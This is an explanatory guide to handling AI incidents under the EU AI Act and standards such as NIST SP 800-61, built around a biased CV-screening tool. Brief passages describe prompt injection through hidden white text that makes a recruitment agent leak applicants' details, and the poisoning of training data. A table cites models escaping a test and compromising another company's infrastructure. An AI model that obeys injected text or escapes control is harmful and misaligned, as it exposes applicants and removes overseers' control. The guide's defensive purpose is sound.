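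The draft standards on logging offer some safeguards. ISO/IEC 24970 would require organisations to protect logged information, taking into account its users' different purposes, and it describes limiting personal data and removing identities. According to VDE's summary of the draft, logs would include user IDs only where privacy permits, and rules would determine who can read, write or delete the logs. prEN 18229-1 also has a clause on log protection and privacy.

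The retailer could replace names in the logs with codes and keep the key outside the recruitment department. Managers would see the team's detection rates and times, while an investigator could identify an individual only for a defined reason, such as a discrimination complaint. The retailer should agree these reasons with staff representatives and exclude the logs from decisions on pay. Using AI to evaluate the recruiters from their logs could itself be a high-risk use, because Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

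These safeguards have limits. Codes do little to hide reviewers' identities in a team of three, where everyone knows who worked each shift. Reviewers can't be anonymous in the log for remote biometric identification, because Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. An employer that controls both the logs and the key to the codes can break its own rules, so someone outside the reviewers' line of management should be able to see who has looked at the records.

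Good logs can also protect recruiters. If a rejected applicant complains, the log can show that the recruiter had little chance of catching the error because the screen hid the misreading and this was the recruiter's 90th CV of the day. To provide that protection, the log needs to record recruiters' working conditions as carefully as their decisions.

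## How does an AI incident differ from a security incident?

A security incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. If a thief copies applicants' CVs from a retailer's server, that is a security incident, whereas if the retailer's CV-screening tool ranks qualified women at the bottom of every list, that is an AI incident, even though nobody broke in and no data leaked. Some events are both, but a company that leaves all incidents to its security team is likely to miss those that are only AI incidents.

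### The definitions side by side

Many security teams follow NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from US federal law. ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard on managing security incidents, belongs to a family of standards whose vocabulary defines an incident as unwanted or unexpected security events with "a significant probability of compromising business operations and threatening information security" (IT Law Wiki, *Cybersecurity incident*).

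For AI, the usual starting point is the set of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets them out, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps those of "AI incident" and "AI hazard".

| Term | What it covers | Must harm have occurred? |
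|---|---|---|
| Security incident (NIST) | An actual or imminent threat, without lawful authority, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or a breach of security rules | No |
| AI incident (OECD) | An AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harms property, communities or the environment | Yes |
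| AI hazard (OECD) | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | No |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to an AI incident but did not | No |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49) | Yes |

Suppose the recruiter corrects a distorted ranking an hour before the rejections go out. The OECD would call this near miss a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would count it as an incident because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, its definition includes "near harm". Two companies can therefore report very different numbers of incidents just by using different definitions. Whichever definition the retailer chooses, it should record near misses, since they reveal the same faults before anyone gets hurt.

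### What the differences change for the response team

An AI incident often has no attacker. All seven of Nelson and colleagues' examples of security incidents involve one, such as someone who deploys ransomware or steals an administrator's password. Their definition doesn't strictly require an attacker, since an employee who emails the applicants' files to the wrong company may also break security policy, but that is still a breach. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which looks at India, describes AI incidents that are neither cyberattacks nor data breaches and come from causes such as design limits or incomplete training data. Software that watches for intruders won't detect these, so the team depends on overseers, complaints and charts of results. It also needs someone who can judge whether a ranking is unfair, a skill companies don't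 usually look for in a security analyst.

In an AI incident, the system may be working as its developers built it. Suppose the software company trained its tool on the retailer's past hiring decisions, and managers had rarely hired people with career gaps. A tool that reproduces this preference has no bug, but the OECD definition still covers the resulting harm because it includes harm from an AI system's use as well as from its malfunction. After a ransomware attack, the team can try to restore a clean backup, but every earlier version of the hiring tool may have the same preference. The team then has to change what the tool learns from or stop using it for this purpose. Engineers shouldn't be able to close a report just because the software meets its specification.

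Sometimes the harm shows only across many cases. On a normal day, 60 people with career gaps apply to the retailer and 12 are shortlisted. Suppose an update halves that number to six. If the applicants' results are independent, chance alone would produce a day with six or fewer about once in 32 days, so one such day is only weak evidence that something is wrong. After a five-day week with 30 people shortlisted instead of 60, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then about 30 people have missed out. No single rejection looks like an incident, so the team must be able to open an incident because of a pattern and then search past decisions for everyone affected. Perset and Aranda explain that the OECD definitions include a "series of events" so that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

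The cause of an AI incident may be in the data or in another company's model, such as a new version of the language model that the CV tool runs on. Security teams know from hacked suppliers that a cause can lie outside their own company, but they are used to looking for it in software and networks. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that responders also treat models, data, prompts, outputs, tool permissions and decision authority as parts of an incident. For the CV tool, the team would need to know which model version produced each score and whom to call at the developer.

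An obvious error may have a less obvious cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an agent's cognitive errors, which come immediately before the incident, from the system and contextual factors that lead to them. If a recruitment agent misunderstands a CV, correcting that one misunderstanding does not change the design decision that led to it.

The team can't always reproduce a failure. A language model may score the same CV differently on two occasions. Failures in AI agents are even harder to reproduce, because agents combine tools, other agents and outside data while they run. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that the conditions behind an agent's failure may never have existed during testing. The team should therefore save the agent's messages, memory and tool versions before anyone restarts it. These records contain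 applicants' personal data, which limits how widely the team can share them.

Testing a repair also takes longer. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, a team that changed nothing would see 100 clean runs in a row about 13% of the time. A team needs about 150 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the fault rate has fallen below 2%.

Finally, an AI incident may harm outsiders who never learn of it. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor has harmed the operator, which gives the operator its own reason to act. The retailer loses little when its lists leave out good applicants, and a rejected applicant can't see how the others did.

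There is some evidence that companies pay less attention to harm that falls on others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In one case with no matching risk in the filings, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

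The gap is partly expected, because companies write these filings for investors. The databases also contain only incidents that became public, so the study can't count harm that nobody noticed. The response team therefore has to find the victims itself, usually from the logs. Someone on the team should also have the job of arguing for the victims when managers decide how urgent the problem is.

### When an event is both

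**Data poisoning** means tampering with the data an AI system learns from. Suppose an attacker gets into the software company's network and changes the training data so that the CV tool marks down graduates of certain universities. The attacker has compromised the data's integrity, and qualified applicants lose interviews. If the security team only closes the network and changes the passwords, the tool will keep marking down those graduates because the model has already learned from the altered data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes existing response models as poorly suited to frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and suggests tools for investigating compromised training data and returning to a version known to be safe.

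In **prompt injection**, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. An applicant could write "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page. A recruitment agent that can send emails is a more dangerous target, since hidden text could make it send other applicants' details to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need to log in to the employer's systems, because the agent already has access.

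Security and AI specialists should handle such events together, partly because each group can destroy evidence the other needs. A security engineer who wipes and reinstalls the system may erase the only record of which applicants it harmed, and an AI engineer who retrains the model straight away may overwrite traces of the attacker.

Pustozerova and colleagues report few documented real-world cases of these attacks so far, because attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing. A retailer with a limited budget should probably prepare first for stolen passwords and ordinary faults in the tool, but prompt injection will become more worthwhile for attackers as agents gain more access.

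The following table sorts six events:

| Event | Security incident? | AI incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to copy CVs from the retailer's server. | Yes | No, because no AI system contributed to the harm. |
| After an update, women with career gaps disappear from the shortlists. | No | Yes |
| The software company finds that fault in a test and never releases the update. | No | No, but it is an AI hazard. |
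| An attacker poisons the training data, and the tool rejects qualified applicants. | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text makes a recruitment agent send applicants' details to a stranger. | Yes | Yes |
| During an internal test, OpenAI's models escape and compromise part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. | Yes | Yes, with AI models as the intruders. |

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that the last event happened in July 2026. The other events are invented.

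### When is an incident serious under the AI Act?

Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the Act has no duty to report ordinary incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incident reporting on 26 September 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Digital Omnibus on AI.

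Article 3(49) lists four harms, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* proposes how to judge each:

- **(a) The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health.** This can include a life-threatening injury, a hospital stay, a temporary or permanent impairment, or a serious psychological illness.
- **(b) A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** A disruption can be irreversible if someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, for example, or if nobody can reliably restore essential records such as patient data.
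- **(c) The infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.** The Commission would limit this to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale.
- **(d) Serious harm to property or the environment.** Damage to property is serious if it leaves the owner unable to use the property as intended, and the loss should be more than 5% of what the owner paid. For a machine that cost €20,000, that threshold is €1,000. For the environment, relevant factors include the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

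The limit on harm (c) is the most debatable of these proposals. The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) of the Act's definition but not in (c). The Commission argues that it must still read (c) narrowly, because Article 73 concerns only serious incidents and authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), one-off or minor issues would not be reportable. A court could disagree, since lawmakers may have considered every infringement under (c) serious enough to report.

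The career-gap fault could qualify even under the narrow reading. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. A rule against career gaps doesn't mention gender, but most of the people it affects are women. But the draft doesn't define "large scale", so it is unclear whether 30 lost places in one company would be enough.

The Commission also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. This description is a poor fit for a tool that works as built. A tool that copies biased hiring decisions may not deviate from anything, so its provider might argue that no incident took place. That argument seems weak, because the Commission's own recruitment examples do not depend on whether the bias was a malfunction, but the final guidance should rule it out.

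### Does human review break the causal link?

A serious incident must lead "directly or indirectly" to one of the four harms. In the Commission's draft, an AI system's error counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without that error. Suppose an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a patient is harmed because a doctor relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment. The Commission counts this as indirect causation, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

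Its other examples are a doctor who misses a condition because an AI system wrongly classified the patient as low risk, a loan refused because of a wrong credit score, and a recruitment tool that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. In the recruitment example, nobody reviews the discarded applications because the employer looks only at those that passed the AI check. The two medical examples are therefore better evidence that human review makes no difference.

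Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) concludes that the harm in the Commission's example of a wrong medical analysis would be reportable. But if the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and physical injuries fall under medical device law. The example shows how the Commission understands causation, but many real imaging errors would not lead to a report under the AI Act.

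The harm must also arise while people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee, and must not be due to "unexpected errors" by users. A doctor who uploads the wrong patient's scan has probably made such an error, but trusting a wrong analysis probably doesn't count as unexpected, because Article 14 names automation bias as something the provider must address.

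#### The objection that the duty is too broad

Seghir and van den Broek, consultants at RSM, call the draft a "consequential expansion" that affects many companies that had expected to avoid the duty. Their concern is understandable, because almost any tool that gives advice contributes to the decisions people make with it, and a provider could have to report harm that a more careful doctor would have prevented. Reports are also a burden because they often lead to further action by the authorities, as Latham & Watkins note. DLA Piper (2025) adds that the Act does not clearly define "incident" or "malfunction".

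It can also be hard to know what would have happened without the AI. Suppose doctors working alone miss a condition in 20% of the patients who have it, and in 50% when an AI system wrongly rates the patient as low risk. If the wrong advice never helps anybody, 20 of every 50 misses would have happened anyway and the advice caused the other 30, or 60%. If doctors miss only 35% with the wrong advice, that share falls to 43%. The Commission's wording is clumsy, but it appears to require only that the harm would probably not have happened without the error. The error could then count as a cause at 60% but not at 43%. A provider can't tell which case applies unless it has compared doctors with and without the advice.

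#### The case for a broad duty

The best argument for the Commission's reading is that the reporting duty would otherwise cover very little. Many high-risk systems produce outputs, such as credit scores or rankings of applicants, for a person who makes the final decision. If that decision broke the causal link, the human oversight that Article 14 requires would also free providers from reporting their systems' errors. A provider could avoid the duty by adding an approval step that users always click through.

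Experiments on oversight support the same conclusion, since doctors and recruiters often accept wrong advice from AI. The Commission describes the duty to report incidents as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. A hospital that sees one wrong diagnosis may blame the doctor, but an authority with reports from six hospitals can see that the doctors all used the same software.

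The broad reading of causation therefore seems right, especially as the draft is fairly strict about how serious the harm must be. The complaint about unclear terms is more convincing. The final guidance could partly address this by specifying whether "large scale" refers to one deployer or to all of a provider's customers. If a fault makes each of 50 shops lose one good applicant a week, it may look trivial in every shop, but the company that supplies their software has to account for 50 applicants a week.

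## How is an AI incident handled, step by step?

An organisation handles an AI incident in much the same order as a security incident. It prepares, detects the problem, judges its urgency, contains it, investigates, corrects the cause, returns the system to service and reviews what happened. AI adds work at each step. The team may need statistics to detect the fault, and it must save a copy of the model before anyone changes it. It must also test the correction on many cases and find the people already harmed by wrong decisions.

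### What the published guides cover

The 2012 edition of NIST's guide set out four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the current edition, Nelson and colleagues replace these with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. They say recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months, so teams should share lessons as they find them. They leave out detailed instructions because these vary too much between technologies and organisations, and they cover only cybersecurity.

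The guides written for AI also come mostly from security specialists. One is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS. It lists algorithmic bias as a type of incident and recommends a playbook for it, but its six sample playbooks all deal with attacks, such as training data poisoning.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security group, counts discriminatory decisions as AI incidents. One of its opening examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. But the guide's detailed procedures cover only attacks, and nobody had attacked the chatbot.

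The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It is little help when a tool that ranks people produces a biased ranking. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* covers harm that occurs without an attacker more fully, but many of its measures, such as content filters, suit chatbots better than a ranking tool.

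A company that uses AI to make decisions about people therefore has to add a good deal to these guides:

| Step | What a security team does | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Lists computers and software, assigns roles, keeps backups | List models and versions, record normal results for each group, agree who may stop a model |
| Detection | Watches networks and accounts for intruders | Watch results across many cases |
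| Triage | Judges which systems and data are at risk | Count the decisions and people affected |
| Containment | Disconnects machines, blocks accounts | Stop, roll back or restrict the model, or give its work to people |
| Investigation | Traces the attacker's route | Compare model versions on the same cases |
| Correction | Removes malware, patches software | Change the data, settings or model, which can create new errors |
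| Recovery | Restores systems from clean backups | Test on many cases, then watch the results for weeks |
| Review | Corrects weaknesses in security | Check that everyone harmed has had a remedy |

### Preparation and the team

The organisation has to decide before an incident who may take a model out of service. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. The example gives no role to the overseer, but the retailer should keep its rule that the recruiter can stop the CV-screening tool without asking permission. An incident lead can then make the decisions that are slower or harder to undo, such as when to restart.

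The lead should come from outside the recruitment department, because that department needs the tool to fill vacancies. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, describes the lead as the single owner of the response, who sets priorities, keeps a live record of the facts and connects the groups working on the problem. Microsoft adds that the lead need not be the best technical expert.

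For the retailer, the team would also include:

- the recruiter who oversees the tool
- the HR analyst who watches the daily charts
- a security analyst, in case somebody has tampered with the tool
- a lawyer
- someone whose job is to argue for the applicants
- an engineer at the software company, with a telephone number that works at weekends.

OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people for an organisation with fewer than 200 employees, and eight to fifteen for one with up to 2,000. Some members can have two roles. If a system produces violent or abusive content, the team also needs rotas and breaks, because staff have to view the material.

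During an incident, the overseer stops the tool, writes down what they saw, and explains how recruiters actually use it. Later, the overseer helps judge applications by hand. They shouldn't lead the investigation, because the team also has to examine their decisions.

Microsoft recommends having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes without knowing the cause. For the CV tool, the obvious measure is to hold all rejections. The two companies also need to agree how long the software company keeps earlier versions and which personal data the logs may contain. If they wait until after an incident to agree on the logs, the data may no longer exist.

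### Detection: when 18% looks like bad luck

Suppose the retailer also uses the CV tool to hire engineers, and 200 people apply each day, 40 of them women. The tool normally shortlists 30% of both women and men. On a Monday the software company installs an update, and the rate for women falls to 18% while the rate for men stays at 30%.

To see how soon anyone could notice, the analyst compares the shortfall with the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of random variation:

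**(expected number − observed number) ÷ √(applicants × normal rate × (1 − normal rate))**

| | One day | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | 40 | 200 |
| Expected on the shortlist at 30% | 12 | 60 |
| On the shortlist at 18% | About 7 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Shortfall in standard deviations | About 1.7 | About 3.7 |

Seven or fewer women would reach the shortlist by chance on about one day in 18, so Monday's result is weak evidence of a fault. A total of 36 or fewer over five days would happen by chance in roughly one in 10,000 five-day periods. A reviewer who looks at applications one at a time would not see the fault, because most women were not selected before the update either.

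The retailer's original rule, that the analyst escalates when a group's rate falls by half, would miss this fault too, because 18% is still 60% of the normal rate. A better rule is to raise an alert when the total for the last five days is three standard deviations below normal, which here means 40 women or fewer. This would usually catch the fault on the fourth or fifth day. It would raise a false alarm about once in 1,000 checks, so if the retailer checks 50 such charts every working day, it should expect around a dozen false alarms a year, which seems acceptable.

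An alert is only a reason to look further. The steady rate for men makes some innocent explanations unlikely, such as a shortage of vacancies, but others remain possible. For example, a careers fair may have brought in many women who were still studying. Applicants can also supply the first warning, and Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems and taking their reports seriously.

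### Triage: how urgent is it?

The alert reaches the HR analyst at six on Friday evening. Security teams judge urgency by factors such as how important the affected system is and what data an attacker may have reached. By those measures this incident looks minor, since the tool is running and no data has leaked.

OWASP's method works better here because it scores several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score for the whole incident, so low scores elsewhere can't offset severe harm to people. OWASP also counts the decisions a faulty system has influenced as part of an incident's "blast radius".

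The analyst can make that count quickly. The tool rejected 164 women in five days, about 24 more than normal. It sends rejections 48 hours after ranking an applicant, so about 98 of the women, who applied from Monday to Wednesday, have already received one. The other 66, who applied on Thursday or Friday, have not. About five more women would lose a place on the shortlist with each further working day.

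The team also checks whether the problem affects other vacancies and other customers. The software company can include small customers in this check by combining their results. Until the team knows more, it should treat the incident as potentially serious under the AI Act, because the European Commission lists excluding candidates by gender as an example of a serious incident.

### Containment: four choices and their costs

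The analyst holds all engineering rejections at 18:20. This protects the 66 women who haven't had an answer and leaves the model untouched. The team can then choose what to do next:

| Choice | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tool for engineering posts | Nobody gets a wrong ranking. | Applications pile up at 200 a day, and vacancies stay open. |
| Roll back to the earlier model | Hiring continues almost as normal. | The update's other improvements disappear, perhaps including security fixes, and the earlier model may have faults of its own. |
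| Restrict functions, so that the tool ranks applicants but cannot reject them | It takes minutes and is easy to undo. | About 145 applicants a day wait for an answer, and the shortlists are still distorted. |
| Send every engineering application to people | Applicants get a decision that does not depend on the tool. | At six minutes each, the work takes 20 hours a day, or four extra reviewers. |

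Reviewers who take over should work without seeing the scores.

The best choice changes as the incident goes on. Restricting the tool is right for Friday night, when the team knows little. From Monday, recruiters can read the applications for urgent vacancies while the rest wait. After that, rolling back is the best temporary solution, provided the earlier version was better.

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, for example hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. The retailer should also set an end date for its rollback. Otherwise it may still be running an outdated model a year later because nobody remembers the reason for the rollback.

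### Why Article 73(6) can conflict with a quick repair

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

Freshfields lists examples from the Commission's draft guidance, including replacing or reconfiguring a component directly involved in the incident, overwriting datasets, turning off monitoring tools that the investigation needs, and modifying logs or decision-making algorithms. Repairing a model almost always involves at least one of these.

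If the software company restores the earlier version for all its customers on Friday night and deletes the faulty one, applicants are safer, but an authority can no longer establish whether the fault came from the training data, a setting or the language model the tool runs on. If the company instead changes nothing for ten working days while it investigates, and its customers keep using the tool, about 48 more women miss the shortlist at this one retailer.

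Paragraph 6 requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. The provider can act during the seven days that paragraph 8 gives the authority to take appropriate measures. According to Latham & Watkins, these measures may include a recall or a sales ban.

A provider might also argue that the restriction doesn't cover a rollback, because a rollback is corrective action and not an investigation. That fits the wording, but the draft's examples describe what a rollback does, and a provider that loses the argument can't recreate the evidence. Paragraph 6 also refers to the period after the report, and a provider might read this as permission to change the system before reporting. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the rule, and an authority would probably view it badly.

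#### What to copy

The practical solution is to preserve the faulty system before repairing it. For the CV tool, a useful copy would contain:

- the model and its exact version
- the data it learned from, with a list of what the update changed
- the settings, instructions and score thresholds
- the week's applications and the score each one received
- the logs, including what the recruiters saw and did.

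The software company should also record each file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses keeping the original outputs, because a model may not give the same answer twice.

The company then sends the authority a first report, which Article 73(5) allows to be incomplete, saying that it is about to roll back the system. Investigators can examine the copy while customers use the earlier version. A good copy also helps the company argue that the rollback did not affect any later evaluation, but the company should still inform the authority before rolling back.

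The guides differ on what comes first. The Coalition for Secure AI wants forensic copies made before containment, while Microsoft puts containment before investigation. For the CV tool, holding the rejections satisfies both, because it stops most of the harm without changing the model. A hospital can't delay patient care in the same way, so if an AI system there is giving dangerous advice, staff should stop relying on it immediately, even if they lose some evidence.

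If the tool runs on another company's language model, the software company can't copy that model. It can only record the version and ask the developer not to retire it. The copy it keeps contains thousands of CVs, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date. It also has to be easy to find, because under the draft guidance providers should answer authorities within 24 hours.

### Investigation: the same applicants, two versions

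The best first step in the investigation is to run the week's 1,000 engineering applications through both versions of the tool. Suppose the earlier version selects 60 of the 200 women and the new one selects 36, while both select 240 of the 800 men. The applicants are identical, so the drop in women selected comes from the update rather than the careers fair.

Next the engineers change one part at a time. The earlier model gives normal results with the new settings, but the new model still gives abnormal results with the earlier settings, so the problem is in the model. They find that the update retrained it on the CVs of engineers whom customers had hired over the past ten years. Most of those hired were men with unbroken full-time careers. Filling a two-year gap in one woman's CV and changing nothing else raises her score from 41 to 63.

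Microsoft warns that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, settings and users' inputs, and that an investigation may narrow down the factors without isolating a single defect. In that case, the team should correct what it can, record its doubts and plan to monitor the system for longer.

The investigation should also establish why the software company released the update. Women made up a fifth of the applicants, so the overall selection rate fell only from 30% to 27.6%, which looked harmless. Nobody had checked women's results separately for each type of job.

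### Why correcting a model differs from patching software

When engineers patch ordinary software, they change the faulty code and check whether the action that failed now works. A model like this one learned its preference for men from data. The preference is spread across many numbers that also affect the model's other decisions, so there is no single line of code to correct.

Suppose the engineers hide career gaps from the model. In a new test on the same applications, the women's rate rises only to 24%, because the model can infer much the same information from part-time jobs and qualification dates. Adding points to every woman's score instead would treat applicants differently because of their gender, which raises its own legal problems, and would not help men with career gaps.

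The engineers therefore choose more balanced training data and retrain the model. This takes weeks and can change every applicant's score, including the scores for shop jobs, where nothing was wrong. The retrained model is another new version and could have new faults.

OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to contain it within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. The software company could meet the eight-hour target by rolling back, but it could not retrain and test a model in four hours, and a team that tried would probably skip the tests. Microsoft's three stages are more realistic. The team reduces the harm in the first hour, extends the measures to related cases within 24 hours, and takes days or weeks to correct the source.

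### Validation and return to service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends bias tests, and checks against performance and fairness thresholds, before a corrected model returns fully to service. The software company should set those thresholds before it sees the results. For this fault, it could require that:

- the selection rates for women and men differ by no more than an agreed amount
- no other group, such as older applicants, does worse than before
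- the tool still selects applicants whom experienced engineers consider qualified
- two CVs that differ only in a career gap get similar scores.

The test needs enough applications that the model was not trained on. With 40 women, a measured rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which could hide most of the original fault. With 1,000 women, the margin is about three points. The retailer would need 25 working days to receive that many applications, so the software company should use stored ones from several customers if data protection law allows it.

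The retailer should keep watching the tool after it passes the test, because new applicants may differ from the stored ones. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with criteria for ending it. Suppose the correction only half works and the women's rate is 24%. The shortlist would still contain 12 or more women on almost one day in four, so a good first day is weak evidence that the correction worked. After 20 working days, 800 women would have applied and about 192 would be on the shortlist instead of 240, a shortfall of 3.7 standard deviations again. A fault half the size takes four times as long to show equally clearly, so the watch period should last at least four weeks.

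During that time the tool can rank engineers again, but a recruiter should confirm each rejection.

### The people wrongly rejected

Restoring the system and its data may repair most of the damage from a ransomware attack, but correcting the CV tool does not help the women it has already rejected.

The retailer can't tell from the totals which 24 or so of the 164 women should have been selected. Reading all 724 applications that the tool rejected that week, from women and men, would take 72 hours, but the comparison between versions can narrow the search. Suppose the earlier version would have selected 26 of the rejected women and nine of the rejected men. Recruiters can read those 35 applications carefully, without seeing the scores, in about six hours. They should also read a random sample of the others, because the earlier version makes mistakes too. The review should include men because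 the same fault may have affected those with career gaps, even though there were too few of them to change the overall rate.

The retailer can send the correct decision to applicants whose rejections the analyst held. For applicants who have already received a rejection, it should reopen the application, explain the error and offer an interview. If someone else has signed the contract for the job, the retailer could offer an interview for the next comparable post. The lawyer should check whether discrimination law also entitles the applicant to compensation. The retailer should not withdraw invitations from people the faulty version selected, because they did nothing wrong.

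A quick response helps more here than a generous one later, because most of the posts are still open after one week. After three months, the retailer could offer little more than an apology.

The retailer also has to remove the faulty scores from the applicants' ordinary files, so that only the preserved copy contains them. The software company must keep that week's decisions out of its training data, or the next model could learn the same preference. It then repeats the search for each of its other customers.

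### Review and closure

The retailer should close the incident only when the corrected version has passed its watch period, every wrongly rejected applicant has had a new decision, and the authority has no unanswered questions. If the lead closes the incident when the tool starts working again, the applicants' new decisions are the step most likely to be forgotten.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. The retailer should change its alert rule in the first week, without waiting for the review, because the same weakness may be hiding other faults.

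For this incident, the review might produce three corrective actions under ISO/IEC 42001. The retailer would replace its rule about rates that fall by half. The software company would test every update separately for each group and type of job, and release updates first to a few large customers, where a fault shows quickly. Each action needs an owner and a date. Reviewers should also ask whether the recruiter noticed anything odd before Friday and, if so, why they did not report it. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm while a late one can do a great deal, so staff should never have to fear raising a false alarm.

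### How to rehearse

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which the team talks through an invented incident. Microsoft asks for at least one exercise a year with a specifically AI-related problem, such as a new type of harm or an unclear cause. Some of the retailer's exercises should involve no attacker, because a team that has practised only for hacked systems may spend the first day of a bias incident looking for an intruder.

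A useful exercise reveals the facts gradually. The organiser first shows the team Monday's chart, with seven women selected out of 40, and asks whether anyone would act. The organiser then shows Friday's total. After the team chooses a containment measure, the organiser announces that the software company's engineer is on holiday, a shop manager wants the tool back by noon, and one rejected applicant has hired a lawyer. Team members must decide who may restart the tool and what they can tell the applicant.

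Some tasks need a practical test, because people tend to say "we would restore the old version" without knowing whether they can. The software company should restore an earlier version in a test environment, copy the current one and check that the copy runs. The retailer should list everyone a particular version rejected in a particular week. It should record how long each task took and what was missing. If the list takes three days to produce, the same delay in a real incident would cause applicants to miss their interviews.

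## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how soon?

The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or the harm spreads across several countries. The deployer must tell the provider and the authority immediately. These duties will apply to almost no companies before 2 December 2027, but the same incident can trigger much shorter deadlines under data protection and cybersecurity laws that already apply.

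### The deadlines in Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets these limits:

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report | When to report earlier |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days after awareness | As soon as the provider establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness | As soon as the provider or deployer suspects a causal link |
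| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness | Immediately |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness | Immediately |

A provider that has confirmed the cause of an incident may not wait for the last day to report it. If the software company's engineers confirm on day 4 that an update to the CV-screening tool was the reason women were missing, the company has to report that day. If they are still investigating on day 15, it has to report anyway. Paragraph 5 allows an incomplete first report and sets no date for the complete one. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider should also submit a first report if nobody can tell after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

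A **widespread infringement** is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across borders. It either affects people in at least two member states besides the one where it began or where the company responsible is based, or involves one company committing the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

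A faulty software update can meet this definition quickly, because it may reach customers in Germany, France and Italy at the same time. It is less clear whether fair treatment of job applicants is a "collective interest". The draft's examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, but it describes the term as an interest that a group of people share, which seems to include fair treatment of applicants.

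The report goes to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, the draft uses the deployer's business location. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an exception for systems that the AI Office supervises. Their providers report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's own member state, which may not be where the harm occurred.

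The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

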